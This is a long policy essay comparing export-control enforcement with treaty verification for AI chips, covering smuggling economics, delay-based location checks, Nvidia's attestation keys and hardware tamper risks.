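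A state that broke a treaty on AI would work at level 4 if it treated the concealment as ordinary intelligence work, and at level 5 if it thought its security depended on the result. Even level 5 may understate the problem, because Nevo and colleagues had in mind an attacker trying to get into somebody else's systems. A treaty party, as Scher and Thiergart assume in their proposal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), already owns the building and employs the guards. To serve a treaty, a check that stops a level 3 smuggler would therefore have to improve by about two levels and keep working while in the possession of the party it is checking.

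### When a check is good enough

Avellar and Grunewald require only that a check make evasion harder. They concede, for example, that tracing a chip through its shipping documents works only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. Their standard suits BIS, which has little money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in those few weeks of 2025.

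Some arithmetic shows why a leaky check can still hurt a smuggler. Suppose that a successful violation brings a gain G, that discovery brings a loss L, and that the chance of discovery is q. The violation pays on average only if

(1 − q) × G > q × L

so the cheat breaks even when q = G / (G + L). A smuggler who buys a server for $100,000 and can resell it for $150,000 gains $50,000 if the shipment gets through and loses $100,000 if the authorities seize it. The break-even rate is one in three. Counting a prison sentence as part of the loss lowers the rate further, and so does competition between smugglers, which squeezes the markup. BIS therefore doesn't have to catch most shipments to make the business unattractive.

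Smugglers also have to take the risk repeatedly. With a one-in-three chance of discovery each time, a smuggler who sends six shipments has about a 91 per cent chance of losing at least one. That figure assumes the chances are independent, so it is too high if the same trick works on every inspector. Still, a business that depends on repeat orders gives enforcers many chances to catch it, and one discovery can expose the other shipments.

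For a state, the same formula gives a much higher required chance of detection. If a secret training run promised a military advantage worth nine times what the state would lose by exposure, inspectors would need a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run to deter the state. Making the violation more expensive would do little. Ten thousand H100s cost about $300 million, so a check that raised the price by half would add $150 million, which a major power would readily pay for a decisive advantage. A state might also need to succeed only once, though inspectors would have more than one chance to notice a run that lasted for months.

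A treaty doesn't always need near-certain detection. A state that values the other side's restraint would lose it if caught, so L may be large, and where the gain G and the loss L are equal, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter. But neither government knows how the other values G and L, and a government that expects AI to decide future wars will put G very high. The honest party also has to consider its own position if the check fails. One smuggled shipment does the United States limited harm, but a forbidden model trained in secret could deprive the compliant state of the advantage it gave up by complying.

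Baker and colleagues respond by combining six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to interviews and intelligence work, so that the system can survive the failure of any one layer. By their own account, this does not yet meet the standard. They expect that states could get around the layers that use chips or attached devices until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but their effectiveness is unclear. A government may therefore have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, much as an export agency does, but with far more at stake.

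### Customers with a state behind them

The contrast between smugglers and states weakens if a government or its contractors end up with the smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the front company was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which denies receiving them. Two Russian trade sites describe recipients with closer ties to the state. ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай* mentions four universities with links to the Chinese army that bought restricted Super Micro servers. CNews' *Американский производитель серверов для ИИ не признал вину в контрабандных поставках* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and state aviation and space research centres among the recipients of restricted Nvidia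 chips.

CNews presents its list as a result of the scheme in the indictment, but takes it from a 2024 report that came out before much of the alleged trade took place. ServerNews does not connect the universities to the defendants. In the Texas case, prosecutors declined to speculate about whether a foreign government was involved. These accounts make it likely that some restricted chips reach Chinese state institutions, but they offer little evidence that Beijing ran the smuggling.

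For a check built into the chip, where the chip ends up matters more than who organised the smuggling. A state laboratory that receives a smuggled chip can study it for as long as it likes, and might learn to copy its attestation key. Enforcers would then face a level 4 or 5 opponent even though a level 3 smuggler had moved the chip. Standards based on the cost of an attack are also weaker when the attack can be reused. If a $10 million research effort, the ceiling for level 4, produced a method that worked cheaply on 17,000 chips, the research would add less than $600 to the cost of each chip, or about 2 per cent of the price of an H100.

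Physical checks are less exposed, because an inspector at a Malaysian warehouse still deals with the local front company, whichever institute is waiting for the servers. A laboratory in China could help the front company forge replies, but it could not easily make a dummy server pass a test that requires computation. So the gap between smugglers and states narrows most for key-based checks and least for inspections in third countries.

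Smugglers in Taiwan have to hide from their own government as well as from BIS. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese authorities are building their own case, have raided the homes of six people, and have indicted nine more over smuggled Nvidia B300 chips. In a treaty dispute, by contrast, the local police might be helping with the concealment.

### Who lets the inspectors in

Smugglers sometimes admit inspectors, as governments that have signed a treaty do, so access is not a clear advantage of treaty verification over export enforcement. Company-1 received Super Micro's auditors in August 2025 and prepared for the Commerce Department's inspection four months later, presumably because refusing would have put its supply of servers at risk. It controlled what the visitors saw, which was more useful to it than keeping them out.

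A treaty does offer an advantage in the terms of access. The parties can agree beforehand that inspectors may return at short notice, open machines, have them run a test computation, and question staff separately. Baker and colleagues go further and propose that devices vetted by both sides intercept the data passing between chips, and that sensors record how much power the chips draw. A visitor to a warehouse can't leave such equipment behind. Thousands of dummies may fool someone for an afternoon, but a declared facility full of them would draw too little power from the first day it was monitored.

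A treaty can also make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties do this and presume that the refusal conceals a more serious violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. BIS can investigate an unhelpful customer or stop its licences, but the owners of a front company can close it and register another. A state cannot start again under a new name, so a record of obstruction should do it more harm.

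These powers still do nothing about hidden data centres, where a government benefits most from controlling its own territory. Even at a declared site, a state with its own chip makers could substitute working but slower processors, which would pass a test designed to catch empty boxes. Inspectors would therefore need to know how a genuine chip performs and measure it. Governments would also limit access to protect their models, whereas Company-1 had no secrets in its boxes to protect.

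Treaty inspectors would also lack the tools that seem to have helped American investigators most. Prosecutors have footage from the warehouse cameras and an account of the defendants' encrypted messages. They also have a grand jury that can demand documents and a defendant who has made a deal, though nobody has said publicly whether he will testify. No inspector could subpoena a rival's defence ministry or offer one of its officials a shorter sentence. The nearest equivalents in the RAND proposal are whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage. Baker and colleagues think the first two depend on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Super Micro's internal controls had a similar weakness, since the people undermining them were colleagues of the people running them.

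In the alleged scheme, the auditors identified servers by serial numbers on stickers, which the conspirators could move from one box to another with warm air. This weakness would be just as serious under a treaty, and no government should accept a sticker as proof of a machine's identity. A key inside the chip that signs replies would be much harder to move to another machine, and if the chip also has to answer quickly, the delay limits how far away it can be.

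## Timing a chip's replies, first for a border and then for a treaty site

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to the computer that sent it. Delay-based location verification uses this limit to work out how far away a chip could be. Brass and Aarne set out a design for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

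More familiar ways of locating a chip can be faked. A chip with a satellite receiver could report its own position to within a few metres, but researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes GPS signals, and satellite signals may not reach a chip deep inside a data centre. A chip could also report its internet address or the wireless networks around it, but one demonstration of how to fake such information cost less than $120. Both methods rely on information that the owner can alter before it reaches the chip. The owner can also interfere with the timing of a reply, but only by delaying it, because no signal can travel faster than light.

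### How a delay becomes a distance

Suppose BIS wants to check an H100 in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server stands in another data centre in the same city. The exchange goes like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number, as in any attestation, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number and returns it.
3. The landmark server stops its clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
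4. It multiplies the elapsed time by the speed of the signal and divides by two, because the message had to travel out and back.

In symbols, d ≤ v × t / 2, where d is the distance from the landmark server to the chip, v is the fastest speed the signal could have travelled, and t is the round-trip time. The random number stops the owner from preparing an answer in advance. Any time the chip spends computing the signature makes it look farther away than it is, so the result is only a maximum distance.

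Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km at the vacuum speed, or within 1,000 km if the verifier is sure the signal went through fibre. Each additional millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 km to the 1,500 km limit.

Brass and Aarne give the formula D = T × 200 for a one-way trip, with T in milliseconds. A landmark server can measure a one-way trip only if the chip has an accurate clock that its owner can't change. If providing such a clock proves too difficult, they suggest relying on the landmark server's clock alone and timing the whole round trip.

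A verifier can learn very little about a chip's distance from a slow reply. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that passed through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500. Round trips between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An owner can also slow a reply on purpose. The verifier can treat a slow reply only as a failure to prove that the chip is nearby.

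With several landmark servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and conclude that the chip lies where the circles overlap. Some methods also estimate the chip's most likely position from typical network delays. Brass and Aarne cite research that brought the median error below 10 km in places with many well-spread landmarks. But these estimates lack the guarantee that the speed limit provides. In one study they cite, attackers who added delays shifted the estimated position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 per cent chance of escaping notice. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmark servers shifted it by about 700 km.

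### Proving that a chip is outside China

BIS mainly needs to know that a chip is outside embargoed countries, so it can often set a time limit on replies instead of estimating the chip's location. If the nearest forbidden territory is d kilometres from the landmark server and v is the signal's maximum speed, any reply that arrives in less than 2d / v must have come from somewhere allowed.

Kuala Lumpur is an easy case. The closest part of China likely to hold a data centre is the island of Hainan, about 1,880 km away, so a reply within 12.5 milliseconds rules out China even if the signal travels at light speed. Seoul is harder, because the Chinese coast is only about 390 km away across the Yellow Sea, and the limit falls to 2.6 milliseconds.

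Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with a landmark server in Osaka, assuming that there is none in Tokyo. Their figures come from real measurements between data centres. A chip in Tokyo replies with a round trip of 9.33 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka at fibre speed. That circle stops just short of China's north-eastern corner. It includes part of North Korea, which Brass and Aarne discount because so little of it is connected to the internet. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the round trip takes 48.48 milliseconds and the circle grows to 4,848 km. The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but it no longer rules that out, so BIS would have reason to investigate.

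The result depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. If the verifier assumes light speed, the chip in Tokyo could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka. That range includes parts of China, so the chip would fail the test although it had never left Japan. Based on their own trials with real delays, Brass and Aarne suspect that such false alarms could occur in more than half of cases under this assumption.

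Setting the time limit by fibre speed would cause fewer false alarms, but some links are faster than fibre. Radio and laser signals travel through the air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so a smuggler who could use them might make a chip appear closer than it was. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 13.6 milliseconds to answer through a perfectly straight fibre, and would fail the 9.6-millisecond limit that fibre speed sets for Osaka. To pass, the smuggler would need a nearly straight radio or laser link across the East China Sea, with almost no delay at either end. A state might build such a link, but few smugglers would.

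Brass and Aarne also worry about dark fibre, unused optical cable that companies can lease to avoid the queues and detours of the public internet. They estimate that a line for a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, falsely reported to be about 100 km away in Gdansk, Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. However, light moves no faster in a leased cable than in a public one, so dark fibre can't beat a time limit calculated at fibre speed. It can only fool a verifier who has allowed extra time for ordinary congestion.

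The simplest way for a verifier to reduce false alarms is to ask repeatedly and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is close and temporary congestion will not slow every attempt. Repetition doesn't help if the route is indirect, in which case the verifier needs a closer landmark server. The verifier could also subtract the time that an ordinary unsigned message takes to reach the same machine. That would cancel delays that both messages share, but the owner could deliberately slow the unsigned message to make the signed one look faster than it was.

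For chips that an inspector has already seen in their racks, the verifier can record the usual delay in their replies and watch for changes. Brass and Aarne suggest treating a sudden rise or fall as a reason to investigate. Chips in one data centre mostly share a network route, so a bad route would set off alarms for the whole building at once, and one visit might resolve the alarms for thousands of chips.

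Brass and Aarne expect the method to deter companies that fear getting caught, and to raise costs for everyone else. Their most demanding category of opponent has large resources and doesn't care about being discovered, and they place treaty verification there for cases where other deterrence fails. A government that signed a treaty and cheated would have those resources, but it would care a great deal about being discovered because it would be trying to cheat in secret.

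### What it would cost

Existing security functions in Nvidia's chips could probably support the method after a firmware update. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has already worked on H100s. Most of the remaining cost is for landmark servers. Brass and Aarne think a few dozen at most would cover the world to counter smuggling. Africa, Australia and the Americas need only several each because they are far from embargoed countries. Parts of Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city.

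Brass and Aarne (2024) tentatively put each server at $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, fifty servers would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, roughly in line with their overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years. Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for developing the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They cite Brass and Aarne for these numbers, although Brass and Aarne's own figures are lower. At Brass and Aarne's running costs, $2.5 million would pay for at least 380 servers, so Avellar and Grunewald's budget would suit a much denser network or one with a permanent staff.

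Either sum is small compared with the trade it would protect. Even $12.5 million is about 2.5 per cent of the value of the servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted in a few weeks of 2025.

### Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, Nvidia introduced an optional fleet-monitoring service that lets customers track the health of their chips. The customer installs a software agent on each server, and the agent sends readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts. According to Nvidia, the portal groups chips by the location where the customer enrolled them and flags errors or unusual power use and temperatures. Nvidia said at the launch that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

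The location feature can indicate which country a chip is in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as the timing method, with Nvidia-run servers as the landmarks. They say it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes neoclouds as cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the company would keep visiting customers after delivery. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen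 Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The requirement might not have caught the scheme in the Super Micro indictment. Company-1 allegedly claimed to be buying servers for its own use, so it may not have counted as a neocloud. Its servers also never needed to come online in Southeast Asia, so the tool would have helped only if Nvidia pursued chips it had sold that never reported. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or penalise customers who ignore it.

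Older chips may be another gap. According to an unofficial copy of Nvidia's installation notes, the tool supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, and runs without it on the H100's generation. If the copy is accurate, a reply from an enrolled H100 shows where the agent is running but is not signed by the chip. Of the three chip types in the Super Micro indictment, only the B200 could sign. The same notes say attestation is unavailable on machines running in Confidential Computing mode. A treaty might need both, since a government would want to keep its models secret while showing where its chips were.

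For export enforcement, these are mostly matters of coverage, which Nvidia and BIS can improve over time. Under a treaty, Nvidia could not own the timing servers, for the same reason that China would not accept Nvidia's signatures.

### From a country to a building

A treaty verifier would use timing for containment, to check that the chips counted at a declared facility stay there. For a facility outside Beijing with 10,000 registered chips, a landmark server in Seoul would be about 950 km away, so even a perfect reply would only place a chip within a circle that also contains Shanghai. More landmark servers along China's borders would shrink the area, but each millisecond lost to an indirect route would add 150 km to a circle's radius, so the verifier could not tell the declared building from a hidden one across the city.

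| Maximum distance | Longest round trip at light speed | Longest round trip at fibre speed | What the reply can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 km | 10 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds | A large region |
| 150 km | 1 millisecond | 1.5 milliseconds | A city and its surroundings |
| 10 km | 67 microseconds | 100 microseconds | Part of a city |
| 1 km | 6.7 microseconds | 10 microseconds | The site and its neighbours |
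| 100 m | 0.67 microseconds | 1 microsecond | Roughly one building |

To confirm that a chip is within 1 km, the verifier needs its reply within 6.7 microseconds (millionths of a second), the time light takes to travel 1 km and back. The landmark server must therefore be at the site. The chip would probably need longer than 6.7 microseconds just to compute its signature. If the signature, the server's software and the network equipment together took 100 microseconds, the verifier could confirm only that the chip was within 15 km.

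It could subtract a standard allowance for those steps, but the inspected state could then complete them faster and use the time saved to keep the chip farther away. With an allowance of 100 microseconds, a state that cut the actual time to 60 microseconds could hide the chip up to 6 km farther away.

Cryptographers avoid this with distance bounding, which takes the signature out of the timed part. The chip first commits to a hidden string of random bits. The landmark server then sends its own random bits one at a time, and the chip answers each with a single bit that depends on both strings, which takes almost no time to compute. Afterwards the chip reveals its string and signs a record of the exchange. To reply in time, a chip that was too far away would have to answer each bit before receiving it. It would guess correctly half the time, so its chance of passing twenty rounds would be about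 one in a million.

The method needs circuits that can answer at once and a short, direct connection to the chip. A chip that replies through software on its server has neither, so achieving a 1 km bound under a treaty might require waiting for new hardware or installing a device beside the existing chips.

### A clock that both governments trust

Brass and Aarne advise against putting landmark servers within easy reach of a hostile state. Someone who takes over a server can make it report false reply times, and physical access makes more attacks possible, such as reading secrets from the server's memory. For export enforcement, BIS can avoid much of this risk by keeping its servers out of China. Treaty verifiers can't do this, because a server that monitors a Chinese facility has to be inside it.

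The host state could try to slow the server's clock, since a clock running at half speed would double the permitted distance. It could also copy the key the server uses to sign its results, or move the server to a new site along with the chips. The parties would need a tamper-evident server, on which interference leaves traces, and inspectors who visited often enough to check for them.

The host would also worry about admitting a rival's computer to a building full of its most valuable models, and it might suspect the rival of using false readings as a pretext for an accusation. The parties could reduce both fears by building a batch of landmark servers together and letting each side pick some at random to take apart before installing the rest. The server would not need an internet connection. It could store its signed results until the host had checked that they contained nothing else and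 inspectors had collected them.

Avellar and Grunewald rate timing as non-invasive, which is its main advantage over a visit from inspectors. Precision of a kilometre does not look impossible, but the verifier would have to install equipment on site and come back to examine it, which removes much of that advantage.

False alarms would also be more serious under a treaty. BIS can write to the company when a chip in Malaysia is slow to answer, but if 500 chips outside Beijing were slow, Washington would have to decide whether to accuse China of breaking the treaty or accept that a network switch had failed. The treaty would have to set out beforehand how long the host had to repair a fault and what inspectors could do in the meantime.

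### Chips that give no reply

Timing doesn't work for chips that can't reply, and a treaty would have to deal with several kinds of them. Some belong to armed forces, which have good reason to keep their computers off public networks. A landmark server at the site could time these chips over a cable, but a military base would still have to admit a rival's equipment and inspectors. If the treaty exempted such bases entirely, a government that wanted to cheat would do the forbidden work there. The parties could instead agree to let each base keep some chips uninspected, but too few to matter.

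Other chips have no attestation key, perhaps because they are old or their maker never fitted one. A landmark server can time their replies, but an unsigned reply could come from a cheap computer nearby while the chip worked elsewhere. For these chips, a treaty would have to rely on seals, cameras and inspectors, unless engineers could attach a signing device that nobody could remove unnoticed.

An unregistered chip is harder still to locate, because the landmark server queries only the chips on its list. An American enforcer can build that list, with some gaps, from the sales records of Nvidia and its distributors. A state under inspection would supply the list of any chips it makes itself.

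Chips also break, and at the replacement rate in the American study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 45 of the 10,000 outside Beijing would fail each year. The host would have to show each failed chip to inspectors before discarding it. Otherwise, it could report working chips as broken and remove them. With a count of real failures for comparison, the host could collect a useful number of chips this way only slowly. To gain the 5,000 chips that worry Scher and Thiergart, it would have to claim that half of its chips had failed.

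### Cameras at the door

Scher and Thiergart's proposal for MIRI relies on inspections and cameras to confirm that chips stay where states have declared them. This approach predates AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers. UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands to confirm that no prohibited work was taking place there. Inspectors of AI chips could also use other methods that Avellar and Grunewald describe, such as placing each camera in view of another to record any interference, or adding laser scanners that detect when someone crosses a boundary.

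A camera doesn't need a response from the chip, so it works for keyless chips and for machines on isolated networks. It also records what comes into the building. If the host brought 2,000 unregistered chips into a declared facility, a camera over the loading bay would show the deliveries, but the landmark server would not detect the chips.

A treaty also does not need precision down to the single chip. Data centres commonly install AI chips in servers of eight, so stealing 5,000 chips would mean moving 625 servers past the camera and onto lorries. Film of the doors is probably enough to detect a theft on that scale.

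Timing checks work better than cameras against the trick in the Super Micro indictment. The host could replace servers with dummies and send the real ones out in crates marked as scrap, which would look innocent on film. A dummy can't sign a reply, so the landmark server would detect the swap at its next check. Timing also takes less labour, because a server can check 10,000 chips a day without help, while someone has to watch the film or trust software to do it.

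The timing checks could be as infrequent as once a day. A chip diverted to a secret 90-day training run would miss about 90 of them, and the host could not know the hour of any check in advance. An inspector who visited four times a year would have far fewer chances to notice, and the host would know about each visit beforehand. The obvious arrangement is to use daily timing checks for chips that have keys, cameras for all the doors, and inspectors to follow up on whatever these systems detect. Avellar and Grunewald recommend much the same combination for export enforcement, with timing as the first line of detection.

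Delay-based verification is nearly usable as it is for export enforcement. Using it for containment under a treaty would require hardening, chiefly landmark servers that both governments trust and chips that can answer within microseconds. Inspections and cameras would need less new engineering, so a treaty signed soon would probably begin with them and add timing later.

### A year of perfect replies

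Suppose all 10,000 registered chips answer within 6.7 microseconds every day for a year, and inspectors find no sign of tampering on the landmark server. The verifier can then conclude that those chips stayed within 1 km of the server, apart from any short absences between questions. None of them spent the year in a secret data centre, so if the state ran one, it used other chips.

Knowing this closes off one way to build a secret data centre, which is to declare chips to the inspectors and then move them. A cheating state would have to obtain chips that had never appeared on any list, which is harder than moving chips it already has.

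Registered chips could still move to an undeclared building across the road and keep replying on time, because a circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometres, enough for a large campus and several buildings beside it. A limit of 100 metres would nearly close this gap but leave only 0.67 microseconds for the reply.

The replies also would not reveal anything about the work. The declared facility could do part of a forbidden job over a fibre link to an undeclared cluster 20 km away while every chip stayed in its rack. The landmark server would not detect this, because it measures only the distance to each chip, and sending data out of the building does not change that distance.

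The replies are also no evidence of where the chips are if the state has copied the keys, since a small computer beside the landmark server could then answer for chips that had been moved elsewhere.

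## Nvidia's attestation keys and secure firmware in the hands of a state

Whether a verifier can rely on a chip's key depends on how the manufacturer puts it into the chip, who certifies it, and who controls the chip afterwards. Nvidia has published much of its procedure.

### From the factory to the verifier

According to the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), each H100 has a private identity key, separate from its attestation key, and a matching public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. Nvidia burns the private key into the chip's fuses, tiny components that can be set only once. It keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private one during manufacture. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a more recent Nvidia post about the Blackwell generation, states that the private key never reaches software,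 firmware or the host computer.

A valid signature shows only that the signer holds some private key. To connect the key with a real H100, Nvidia's certificate authority signs a certificate, a digital document that ties the public key to that chip. Nvidia can later revoke the certificate. When someone challenges the chip, the exchange goes like this:

1. At each full reset the chip produces a second key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with its identity key.
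2. The verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits.
3. The chip puts the number into a report together with measurements of its software, and signs the report with the attestation key. A measurement is a short code calculated from a piece of software, and any change to the software changes the code.
4. Nvidia's attestation service checks the signature, follows the certificates back to Nvidia, and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any of them.
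5. The service compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for that chip model and driver version.
6. The service returns a signed result, and the verifier decides whether to accept the chip.

Anyone who extracted the identity key could certify as many attestation keys as they liked, so the whole chain depends on the number in the fuses staying secret. A verifier can also check attestations itself on a network with no internet connection, as a landmark server at a military site might have to, but Nertney warns that its information about revoked certificates may then be out of date.

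The signed report therefore covers the random number, the chip's identity and the software the chip started with. It contains no location, so the verifier has to infer that from the timing. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the measured software as the driver and the start-up firmware, but the user could not tell what the driver values covered. A verifier can confirm that these values match Nvidia's reference values without knowing what the software does.

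Secure boot stops the owner from falsifying all of this with altered firmware. Once Nvidia's firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks any change until the next reset. Nvidia added these protections over several generations. The V100 checked that firmware was authentic, the T4 encrypted it to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws, and Ampere chips had a separate microcontroller that checked whether the firmware was still valid. The H100's root of trust, the component on which all the other checks depend, is inside the chip.

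### Why the keys suit export enforcement

BIS has to take Nvidia's word that it destroyed the extra copies of the private keys, issued certificates only to real chips, and signed only firmware that works as claimed. But BIS can demand Nvidia's records, and Nvidia has little reason to help a smuggler forge a reply, since doing so would risk prosecution and the rest of its export business.

The data centre in Kuala Lumpur doesn't have to trust Nvidia or BIS. It accepted the check when it bought the chips, and it only has to keep them running and pass on their replies. If its managers suspect Nvidia of spying, they can buy from another supplier. BIS doesn't have to trust the data centre, because the data centre can't sign a reply without the chip or its key.

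Certificates also make some failures easy to repair. If BIS learned that somebody had copied the key of one H100, Nvidia could revoke that chip's certificate, and replies signed with the key would fail verification from then on. The owner would have to explain why a chip it still possessed could no longer be authenticated. This works only if BIS finds out about the copy, but an enforcement agency that tolerates some evasion can accept that limit.

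### When the issuer belongs to a rival

Under a treaty, the key issuer may be on the same side as the inspected party. An issuer that wanted to help its government cheat could certify an ordinary computer as an AI chip, keep copies of the private keys, or sign firmware that reported false measurements. In each case the signatures would pass every test on the list above.

Each side's fears depend on whose chips the data centre uses:

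| Chips and their location | Verifier | What the verifier would fear | What the host would fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in the United States | Beijing | Nvidia has given Washington copies of the keys | Little from the chips themselves |
| Nvidia chips in China | Washington | Chinese engineers have extracted the keys | Hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and replies that Washington has forged |
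| Huawei chips in China | Washington | Huawei has given Beijing copies of the keys or signed dishonest firmware | Little from the chips themselves |

China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors that would give the United States access, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators worry more specifically that location verification could become a way to monitor Chinese users. Nvidia's denials may well be true, since a proven backdoor would lose it customers everywhere, but Beijing cannot confirm them because the encryption that stops criminals from studying Nvidia's firmware also stops foreign governments from checking it for hidden functions.

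The H100 can use Confidential Computing only with a suitable central processor, such as those Intel and AMD make. Intel's attestation service checks the processor's evidence, passes the H100's evidence to Nvidia's service, and combines the results. A Chinese verifier inspecting an Intel-based H100 server in Texas would therefore rely on two American companies.

Governments could share the power to certify fairly easily. Certification requires only a chip's public key, so each government could examine a chip and issue its own certificate for it. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a processor for network traffic, has extra slots for a customer's certificates, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. However, Nvidia does not support outside certificates for the security chips in its network switches. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes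 hardware designs, has a specification that covers any organisation issuing identity certificates under its own root key. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD contributed to it.

A second certificate would stop Nvidia or Huawei from faking the existence of chips, but it would not show that no copies of the private key existed or help against dishonest firmware.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation AI chips are robust. They describe the industry's track record as mixed at best. Individual researchers with small budgets have bypassed leading companies' hardware protections several times. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technologies.

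Such counts partly reflect how hard people are looking, so a low count at another company might only mean that fewer experts had looked for flaws. Intel's staff found all 21 of the hardware flaws it discovered in its products that year, and academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Security has made some progress, and publicly known iPhone jailbreaks now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

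In published work, researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections of this kind. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's design does not cover. A cloud customer can accept that limit because the cloud company guards its buildings and has a reputation to protect. Under a treaty, however, the guards work for the government that might want the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras as a partial answer, but cameras in a declared facility would not reveal an attack on a chip of the same model in a laboratory elsewhere.

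Before a chip reaches its owner, its designer could include a hidden weakness, or its manufacturer could add one without the designer's knowledge. A verifier inspecting another country's chips would have to suspect both, whereas hardware security researchers often assume that the designer is honest and the factory is suspect.

Manufacturers also can't repair many hardware flaws after a sale. The first code that a chip runs is often in read-only memory, which nobody can update. If Nvidia found a serious flaw in that code, it could fully fix the problem only by replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. One study they cite estimates that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

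Commercial pressure makes the problems worse, because the same chip would run the AI work and check it. Better security can reduce speed or delay a launch, and a hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to accept slower chips.

### What engineers could repair

Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties might be able to revoke the manufacturer's signing key and give an agreed verifier the authority to approve firmware instead. Rival governments would probably insist that both sign each update. That would prevent either from adding a hidden function, but it would also let either delay an urgent repair. Even then, a hidden function in the read-only start-up code would run before any firmware the two governments had approved.

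The governments would also need reference values that didn't come from the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides jointly simulate an honest start-up inside a system that keeps the host's code private, but they would first have to trust that system.

Another remedy is a hardware security module, a region of the chip used only for security. It would be much simpler than the rest of the processor, so experts could examine it more thoroughly. Baker and colleagues say that Nvidia's chips have a general-purpose control processor instead, and they recommend developing an open-source module and building it into leading AI chips. Inspectors would have to check that the module controlled the chip and was not a decoy.

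Several experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed thought that separate modules would improve security. One of them also said that researchers had broken every such module they had obtained. That is one expert's impression and probably an exaggeration, but it is a reason to expect that a separate module would reduce the problem but not solve it.

Engineers can check whether a chip matches its published design by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Chip companies already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors would examine a random sample. They would also need to show that the design itself contains no backdoor.

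A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could strip many copies of the chip at once, each down to a different layer. For a 100-layer chip, they would destroy 100 H100s, worth about $3 million in total, plus more for repeat images. That is affordable for a treaty, but the method works only if the copies are identical. If a factory had altered one chip in a hundred, inspectors who looked at a single layer of each chip would probably miss the change. To catch such selective tampering, they would have to examine more of each sampled chip, perhaps only within its security module.

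Nvidia's keys can already prove a chip's identity for export enforcement, and a treaty could use keys of this kind after hardening. A new design might let each chip generate its own private key while inspectors from both governments recorded the public half, so that neither manufacturer would ever have a copy to destroy. For chips already in use, an inspector could request a signature and check it against the register, which is far better than reading a sticker. The inspector should also run a test computation to confirm that the machine with the key is a working AI chip.

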